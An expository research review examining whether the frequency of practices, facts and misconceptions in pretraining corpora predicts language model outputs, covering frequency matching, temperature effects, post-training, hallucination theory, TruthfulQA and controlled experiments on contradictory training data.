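# Does how common a practice is in pretraining data predict how often language models reproduce it?

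## How the share of a practice in the training text becomes a rate in the output

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of existing text that can run to trillions of words. A corpus that large contains textbooks and well-tested software, but also insecure code, stereotypes, false claims and abuse. Each of these is a practice, meaning any recurring way of doing or saying something that a researcher can count in text.

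If three in ten of the database queries in a corpus are unsafe, the arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect that three in ten of the queries the model writes will be unsafe too. This applies only to queries in the same kind of context, and only when the model has had no training beyond pretraining and its output is sampled from its unaltered probabilities.

### What the training loss measures

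Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes the corpus one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example "The food was", after which "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" might all get a sizeable share of the probability. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so a line of code or a false claim has a probability just as a single word does.

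Training compares each prediction with the token that came next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows large as it approaches zero. The average over the corpus is called the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining reduces it through many small adjustments to the model.

Now, the same context turns up many times with different continuations. "The United", the example in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024), leads to "States" in some documents and "Kingdom" in others. Write q(a|x) for the share of continuation a among all the places where context x occurs in the corpus, and p(a|x) for the probability that the model gives it. The average loss in context x is then

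−Σ q(a|x) log p(a|x), summed over all continuations a.

Suppose x is the opening of a database query and a share q = 0.3 of its continuations in the training text are unsafe. A model that gives the unsafe form a probability p of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, using natural logarithms. At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.765. At p = 0.3 it is 0.611, which is the minimum, because the slope of the loss, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p = q. A model that gave the unsafe form no probability would have an infinite loss.

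Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, prove the same for any number of continuations. They study recommendation systems that predict a shopper's next item, but the loss is identical. Where the loss is at its minimum, the ratio q(a|x)/p(a|x) is the same for every continuation, and since the shares and the probabilities both add up to one, that ratio must be one. The proof treats the model as a table with a separate row of probabilities for each context. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a real network is not such a table, so the result describes the best case that training pushes towards.

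In this best case, called frequency matching, the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its share of the training text in that context. The loss does not depend on whether a continuation is true, safe or kind.

A practice is rarely a single string. Programmers can write the same unsafe query in many ways, and the rate of the practice is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's probabilities still match its accuracy when added up this way. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer) and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In base models, which have had only pretraining, confidence matched accuracy well as long as the model answered directly, without writing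 out its reasoning first. Where about 70% of the answers agreed, the agreed answer was right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The study compared confidence with accuracy on test questions, not with shares in a corpus, so it supports frequency matching only indirectly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect a practice's rate in the output to roughly match its share of the training text. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down by a common factor would lower the loss, a large network should have found that easy improvement during training. This is less certain for rare practices, because developers usually stop training when the average loss no longer falls much, and Han and colleagues point out that rare continuations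 hardly affect that average. A practice that makes up one case in ten thousand in the training text may therefore appear less often than that in the output.

### Overall frequency and conditional frequency

A rate in the output is an average over prompts. Let μ(x) be the fraction of prompts that present the model with context x. A model that matches frequencies then produces practice a at the rate

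Σ μ(x) q(a|x), summed over all contexts x.

The overall frequency of the practice in the corpus is the same sum with the corpus's mix of contexts in place of μ. The two sums are equal when people's prompts have the same mix of contexts as the training text, or when the practice is equally common in every context. There is no particular reason to expect either condition to hold.

In a hypothetical corpus of code, 80% is hobby scripts and 20% is reviewed projects. A certain flaw appears in 30% of the hobby scripts and 5% of the reviewed projects, so its overall frequency is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If every prompt looks like part of a reviewed project, a model that matches the flaw's frequency in each kind of code produces it 5% of the time. If the prompts are split evenly between the two kinds, the rate is 17.5%. Only a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would produce the flaw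 25% of the time whatever the prompt.

A quality signal separates them, which is a feature of a text, such as its source, style or format, that distinguishes careful writing from careless writing. The 5% and the 30% are conditional frequencies, meaning how often the practice occurs among training texts that resemble the present context. The definition relies on resemblance because almost any prompt of a few dozen words is new, so the corpus contains no exact match to count. Experiments are needed to find out which resemblances a model uses.

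There is good evidence that, as training proceeds, models' predictions come to track how often a word follows the few words before it more closely than how common the word is overall. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. Early on, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with each word's overall frequency. That correlation later weakened, while the correlations with the word's frequency given the previous one, two, three and four words peaked in turn. It is harder to establish whether models also condition on something as diffuse as the care that went into a file.

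At the scale of whole documents, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared the frequency of 24 stylistic features in training text and in the output of 13 models. Numbered lists were on average about 19 times as common in the output as in the corpus, and semicolons about 3% as common. Mahapatra attributes much of the gap to "context shift", meaning that people mostly ask models for explanations, so the output reflects the style of expository documents rather than that of the whole corpus. This is the difference between μ and the corpus mix. Counting lists in expository documents alone would test this explanation directly, but the comparison uses a sample of the entire corpus. It also uses outputs generated at a temperature of 0.7, and temperature shifts rates too.

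### Temperature

A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure draws tokens from them. In ordinary left-to-right models, sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Diversity in Language Models*).

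With two options and T = 0.5, that means squaring each probability and dividing by the sum of the squares. A practice at 30% becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%, and one at 70% rises to about 84.5%. At T = 0, the procedure always picks the most likely option, so the rates become 0% and 100%. This is amplification, meaning that the output is more lopsided than the training text, and it requires no change to the model. In the invented code corpus, T = 0.5 lowers the flaw's rate from 30% to 15.5% for hobby-style prompts and from 5% to about 0.3% for project-style prompts. Even if the two kinds of prompt were as common as they are in the corpus, the overall output rate would be about 12.5%, half the flaw's frequency in the corpus.

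Temperature applies to tokens rather than practices, so lowering it can make the more common practice the less common one in the output. Suppose 60% of continuations follow one practice, split equally among three wordings that each start with a different token, and 40% follow a rival practice that has only one wording. At T = 0.5 the first practice's share falls to about 43%. At T = 0 it never appears, because each of its wordings has a probability of 20% and the rival's has 40%.

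The measured effect of temperature varies a good deal. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found that 93% of ten-token sequences in a model's output were absent from its training corpus with standard sampling, and 71% at a temperature of 0.5. The figure was 98% for text that people wrote after the corpus's cutoff date. Lower temperature clearly moves output towards stock phrases. But when Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write stories about people in 60 occupations, always taking the most likely token raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. A small change would be expected if most prompts already leaned heavily towards one gender, since lowering the temperature can't add much to a probability that is already 95%.

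The sampling procedure can matter more in other designs, such as diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several passes. Che and colleagues found that one such model, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to a female protagonist in a story about a manager, but its default sampler produced a female manager in only 21% of the stories.

### Training after pretraining

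Few people use a base model directly. Developers first put it through post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is fine-tuning on example requests paired with good answers. It normally keeps the cross-entropy loss, so it still pushes the model towards matching frequencies, but now those of the new examples. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better, either through reinforcement learning or through a more direct method, direct preference optimization (DPO). It makes the preferred answers more probable rather than matching the shares in a corpus.

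Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after instruction tuning and another after both instruction tuning and DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, meaning that their confidence was close to their accuracy, but the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. These results concern confidence in factual and mathematical answers, so they don't show which practices become more or less common.

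### Four candidate answers

There are four plausible explanations of what determines how often a model reproduces a practice, and they predict different rates for the invented code corpus at temperature 1.

| What sets the rate | Flaw rate, hobby-style prompts | Flaw rate, project-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency in the corpus | 25% | 25% |
| Frequency within the context, including its quality signals | 30% | 5% |
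| Correct or better practice, favoured beyond its frequency | below 30% | below 5% |
| Post-training | depends on the later training | depends on the later training |

The accounts are compatible. A base model might match the frequencies in its training text within each context, and post-training might then change all of those rates.

Models could favour correct practice beyond its frequency in the training data. The mathematical proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a perfect fit and real models generalize. Correct answers may follow one rule while errors vary in many ways, which could make the correct answers easier to learn. Such a preference is hard to distinguish from other effects. Reviewed code is both more correct and more careful in appearance, so a fair test has to hold appearance fixed while varying correctness. Sampling at a low temperature also makes a flaw rarer wherever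 the better practice is already in the majority, which looks just like a preference for correctness.

### Counting, retraining and comparing checkpoints

The easiest way to choose among these accounts is to count how often a practice occurs in the corpus and check whether the counts correlate with the outputs. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) did this with Pythia, a family of open models, and its training corpus, the Pile. The study counted how often phrases from a question and phrases from its answer occurred in the same document, then correlated the resulting conditional frequencies with the probabilities the models gave to the answers. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam that also involves reasoning, and not significant for translation.

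A correlation between training text and model output does not establish its cause. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models did better on test items with more related phrases in the Pile, and they note that this could reflect memorization or better generalization where relevant text is plentiful. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that, across 215 countries and territories, those mentioned more often in the corpus of the open model OLMo-2-13B also tend to have a larger area, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model that always picked the country with more mentions as the larger would often be right, and its answers alone would not show whether it relied on mentions or on geography.

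Counting also requires access to the corpus, which most commercial developers do not give. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a series that scores companies on what they disclose, reports that every company in its 2023 edition was opaque about training data. The overall scores of six developers fell between 2024 and 2025, Meta's by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Researchers can still measure what a closed model produces, but they have to substitute another corpus for its training data, as Mahapatra did by using the Pile for commercial models. A ratio computed that way reflects both the model's behaviour and the difference between the two corpora, and nobody outside the company can separate them.

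Researchers can test whether the data causes a model to reproduce a practice by training models on different amounts of it, including none, and keeping the rest of the training setup fixed. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on several corpora and found that models scored higher on a test when the word frequencies in their corpus were closer to the test's. Since corpora also differ in genre and curation, they then filtered documents within a single corpus, keeping the amount of training text fixed. Scores on the target tests rose almost in a straight line as the word frequencies drew closer, while other tests showed no such trend, which is much stronger evidence that the data made the difference.

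*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a still more controlled experiment, which trained very small models on a correct answer and one consistent false answer in varying proportions. When the two were equally common, the models gave the false answer the higher probability in 52.8% of test pairs. When the false answer made up 80% of the data, they did so in 90.4%. Like sampling at T = 0, these figures reflect only which answer was more probable, so they should not be read as output rates.

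Retraining is expensive, so most models retrained this way are small. The largest that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch for their comparison of corpora had 3.36 billion parameters. Removing documents that contain a practice also removes everything else in them, so a drop in how often the model reproduces the practice may partly reflect the loss of the surrounding topic.

Comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different stages of training, shows when a rate changes. If the rate differs between the base model and the instruction-tuned version, something in instruction tuning changed it, though the comparison does not identify which examples were responsible. The comparison also needs enough measurements to detect a change. Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference in how far their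 style departed from the corpus, and concluded that instruction tuning does not make the departure worse. In one pair, however, the average amplification rose about thirteenfold, from 8.08 to 104.60, and even that difference was not statistically significant. With results this noisy, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that instruction tuning has no effect.

The recent paper *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* combines the designs. It counts how many mentions of each country a model has been trained on by each saved checkpoint, and also describes separate experiments that change how often names appear in synthetic and natural data. The counts show whether a model's answers change as its exposure grows, and the experiments can show whether exposure is the cause.

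## Factual errors: rarely stated facts and popular misconceptions

A language model can get a fact wrong because its training text seldom stated the truth, or because the text often stated a falsehood. A model that makes up a birthday for a little-known academic probably had few or no documents from which to learn the right date. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis appears on many web pages, so a model that repeats it may simply be reproducing a common practice. It is less clear how frequency matching could explain the made-up birthday, since the wrong date may not occur in the corpus at all.

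### Counting the documents that state a fact

It is hard to count how often a corpus states a fact, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Researchers usually count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. If the question is where the poet Dante was born, they count documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for thousands of trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus held around ten such documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

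People who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, so a little of the drop may reflect a weaker model overall.

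These counts are rough. Of 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues read, only a third contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But it does matter that the two names occur together. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents mentioning either one alone.

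Models' accuracy on a fact depends on how many times it appears in the corpus, which is a problem for pure frequency matching, where only shares count. If a corpus gives a single date for someone's birthday, that date has a share of 100% whether it appears once or ten thousand times, and a model that fitted the corpus perfectly would get it right in both cases. Real models fall well short of a perfect fit in rare contexts, so they can invent a false answer even when the corpus contains only the true one.

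*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages. For each fact, the researchers counted the documents in OLMo's training corpus that mentioned both the subject and the answer. At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the probability that the model recalled a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of this count. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 after 125 billion. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that.

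The correlation of 0.93 describes how the chance of recall changes with frequency, but recall of individual facts is much less predictable. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the best frequency cut-off, predicting that the model would recall every fact above it and none below. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of facts. Predicting that the model would recall every fact would have been right for roughly 80%. In Spanish, the cut-off rule was right for only 60% of facts.

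The rule also failed for many facts that the model got right despite their being rare in the language, including 209 in Arabic and 238 in Korean. Liu and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The model's internal representations support this explanation, because they were more similar between these questions and their English versions than between the questions it got wrong about rare facts and theirs. Many of the successes involved relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, so I expect some were lucky guesses.

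Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models store such facts. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, one fixed linear transformation (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) turns the model's internal state for any musician into the state from which it produces the instrument. They tested each transformation by using it to edit the model's state and change its answer, for example from the trumpet to the guitar for Miles Davis. The share of edits that worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject (here, the musician) and the answer (the instrument) occurred together in the training text. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59).

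More than 90% of the edits worked once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in the similarly sized GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached that number early or late in training made no difference. But a model can also recall facts it does not store in this form. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and 44% of the edits for that relation worked. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars when its prompt included five examples. Nobody has yet explained how it does this.

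Larger models are better at recalling rare facts, but accuracy improves slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that high accuracy on rare facts might take about a quadrillion parameters, and thought letting models look up documents was more promising. Their forecast dates from 2022 and deserves little weight now, but the problem has lasted. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes persistent failures on rarely stated knowledge, even though scaling has improved average performance.

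### From the more familiar name to the right answer

Frequency can also produce errors that no document contains. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but OLMo-2's training corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil. When asked which is larger, a model that picks the country mentioned more often will answer France.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* uses questions like this to separate three ways of choosing an answer: by how often each name occurs, by its position in the question, and by the true values. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from these three features. They then removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

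They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of synthetic sentences that state correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models at first chose the more frequent name, then mostly chose whichever name stood in a particular position, and from about step 2,500 increasingly chose the right answer. With 0.01% or none, they kept choosing by position until training ended. With 1%, they skipped that phase and began to learn the comparison within the first 1,000 steps. The initial preference for frequent names was similar in every case, peaking around step 200 and fading by step 1,000.

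To test whether uneven frequencies cause this preference, the researchers selected text that mentioned each country about equally often. Names in natural text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. In the OLMo-2 corpus, for instance, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. With the balanced text, the preference was much weaker and the models learned the right answers sooner. This is good evidence of a causal effect, although selecting text by country also changes its topics, and the experiment could not separate the effect of topic from that of frequency.

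The same order appears in much larger models. At the first public checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the correct answer was the *smaller* item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those versions, so partial knowledge of the answers is an unlikely explanation. The 32B model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

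Even a model that has learned the comparison may keep some bias toward the more frequent name. In the small models, accuracy late in training was still higher when that name was the right answer. A test made up mostly of such questions would overstate what the model had learned.

Frequency also predicts less well when a question calls for reasoning. Wang and colleagues correlated phrase counts with model probabilities and found the strongest correlations for trivia. They divided the subjects of a broader exam into those that mainly require knowledge and those that require calculation or logic. With three-word phrases, the correlation was above 0.35 for trivia, above 0.25 for the knowledge subjects, and weaker for the reasoning subjects. With five-word phrases, the two groups of exam subjects looked similar, so the contrast depends partly on phrase length. As models grew, the correlation rose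 for trivia but fell for the exam, while accuracy improved on both. In translation, larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in any training document.

### Facts stated only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model will sometimes state rare facts, rather than avoid errors about them by never stating any. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the text. It assumes ideal conditions, in which the corpus contains no errors and each document states at most one fact.

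Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 concern 40 famous people, mentioned 20 times each, and 200 concern people mentioned only once. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern somebody new at the share of statements whose fact has appeared exactly once, which here is 200/1,000, or 20%. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people mentioned only once, the source probably has many more such people who haven't appeared yet.

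A model that matches the source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in the corpus. If it gave all of its probability to the 240 birthdays in the corpus, it would be miscalibrated, because those make up only about 80% of what the source produces. The corpus contains no information about the missing birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so about 20% of the birthdays the model generates will be false, even though the corpus contains no false ones.

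The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. The 200 people who come up once are 83% of the 240 people in the corpus, but the estimate doesn't use that figure. The errors don't have to be about those 200 people, whose number is used only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate is no lower than

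s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With 1,000 examples the third term is far larger than 20%, so the formula guarantees nothing. With a billion, the second and third terms together come to about one percentage point, and a well-calibrated model with s = 20% must err at least 19% of the time.

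*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the argument with controlled simulations, in which the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Upweighting about 6% of the training examples halved that rate in some cases but made the model less calibrated, a trade-off the theory predicts.

A model can match frequencies well and still produce a practice absent from its training text. The simulated source keeps introducing new people with their true birthdays. The model also introduces new people, but it has no way of getting their birthdays right. Kalai and Vempala's argument does not extend to every factual error. They see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that usually appear more than once, such as the titles of published articles, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. They suggest that such errors may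 have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

Post-training can break the link, because it doesn't have to preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a fact. But when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

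They blame the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would expect to gain half a point. This account of the incentives is plausible, but they support it with an argument and a survey of benchmarks, and do not compare models trained under the two grading schemes.

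### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions pose the opposite problem, because the wrong answer appears often in the corpus. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the training distribution. To elicit such answers, they wrote the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA*, which span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, replied that it can help.

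The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so they also recorded whether answers were informative. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models often gave vague answers, which counted as truthful, and this could explain part of the trend. But larger models also did worse when the researchers compared the probabilities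 of fixed true and false answers, a test in which models can't give vague answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the training text more closely, including its popular falsehoods. Frequency matching also predicts that larger models will do worse wherever the falsehood is the more common answer.

However, the benchmark probably cannot measure the effect of frequency. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, without testing them. The 58% therefore describes questions chosen to be difficult for that model, and is a poor measure of how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in general. The main results also use a temperature of zero, so a falsehood with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with a probability of 99%.

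Lin and colleagues tested whether awkward wording caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although they were not used to select the questions. These results make it likely that the content of the questions caused many of the errors.

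These results do not show that the errors follow the frequency of the misconceptions, because nobody counted how often the training text asserted each falsehood and how often it asserted the truth. Counting documents that mention both knuckles and arthritis would not be enough, since an article debunking the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis mentions both too. A proper test would choose claims without looking at the model's answers and count assertions and denials separately. Even then, a question about superstition might lead a model to imitate a superstitious writer, whatever the overall counts. Only controlled training on right and wrong answers can vary the proportions directly.

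### Misconceptions in recent models

Recent models do much better on these questions. In a small check reported in *Telling FIBS* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answered 33 of 40 randomly chosen TruthfulQA questions correctly (82.5%) and five incorrectly, and gave no clear answer to the other two. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 91%. The improvement over GPT-3 is larger than the percentages suggest, because GPT-3's 58% includes refusals to answer, while this check counted only correct answers.

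Multiple-choice scores are harder to interpret. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple test-taking tricks could beat the original multiple-choice version. An official revision then gave each question one correct and one incorrect answer, and current models approach the human baseline on it. But Namjoo and colleagues found that a simple classifier that used only six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words, and never saw the question, picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. Negation was by far the most useful feature, presumably because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. A model that had only become more likely to deny things would score better on this test.

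Post-training probably explains much of the real improvement. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is easier than correcting errors about rare facts, because the training text usually contains both the popular myth and the truth, and post-training only has to make the truthful answer more likely. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, post-training can at best teach the model to answer "I don't know".

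The size of the contribution is uncertain, because the models that followed GPT-3 also differ from it in pretraining data and scale. Prompts also affect the results. Lin and colleagues found that instructing GPT-3 to be truthful made it more truthful, but did not significantly increase the share of answers that were both true and informative. The questions and their reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

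## Contradictory answers in training: what makes a model prefer one

Researchers who write the training text themselves can control how often it gives right and wrong answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained models from scratch on text in which each math problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once solved wrongly. The two solutions have the same format, and nothing marks either as more reliable. A model that matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between right and wrong solutions, so an unequal split would show that something other than frequency influenced the model.

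### Random errors and consistent errors

Each corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions in English. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which correctly gives 2x + 15. In one version, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in the bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

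Ordinary text contains both scattered and consistent errors. People who misremember a date give different wrong dates, but people who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis all make the same claim.

### Mass splitting

Studies of contradictory data usually test whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one wrong answer. Krestnikov's largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned a higher probability to the correct solution than to a random error 87.4% of the time. Most of this apparent preference for the truth comes from the way the test works.

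A problem in this corpus has 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but cannot predict which error a particular problem will get. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4% (50% divided by 12). The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model would produce wrong solutions as often as they appear in its training text. Krestnikov calls this "mass splitting", where "mass" means probability.

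His corrected measure compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)), summed over every false form i.

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. It is also 50% for a model that has memorized the specific error in the corpus and gives it the other half of the probability. A share above 50% therefore means that the correct solution gets more probability than expected from its frequency in the corpus.

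| Parameters | Pairwise wins, random errors | Corrected share, random errors | Corrected share, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution, and its advantage was 9 points rather than the 37 that the pairwise test suggests. The smaller models were bad at the mathematics and gave some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus, so their low scores do not mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest still gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

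The preference for correct answers can appear in models with fewer than 86 million parameters. In a different corpus, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the preference was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million. It doesn't seem to keep growing with model size. For models of a newer design, with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was 54.5% to 56.8% on problems that were not in their training text. For a model of the older design with 413 million parameters, the share was only 51.2% on the same test, so the architecture may matter too.

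When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had consistently swapped names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs.

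Frequency still had a large effect when the correct solution had an advantage. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. Frequency matching predicts that the correct solution's share would be 50%, 33.3% and 20%, but it was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The models became more likely to err as errors became more common, but by less than frequency matching predicts.

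At temperature zero, splitting probability among several errors can change what a model writes, just as splitting a practice among several wordings can. In the corpus with four errors per correct solution, the errors together had about 64% of the probability and the correct solution had 36%. If the four errors had shared their probability equally, each would have had only 16%. This probably helps explain why models trained on random errors solved more new problems at temperature zero (52.8% at 86 million parameters) than models trained on a consistent false rule (35.5%).

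### Two withdrawn experiments on compression

Krestnikov began with the theory that a model might favour correct answers because they are easier to compress. Reducing the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to compressing the training text, and one rule that generates all the correct answers takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. If models favour whatever takes the least space to store, they should favour the truth over random errors but not over a false rule that is just as simple. They should also favour the truth more strongly as the false rule becomes more complicated.

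To test this, he gave the smallest model several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. The correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten, which seemed to confirm the theory. But adding rules also splits the probability among more wrong answers. On the corrected measure, the correct solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

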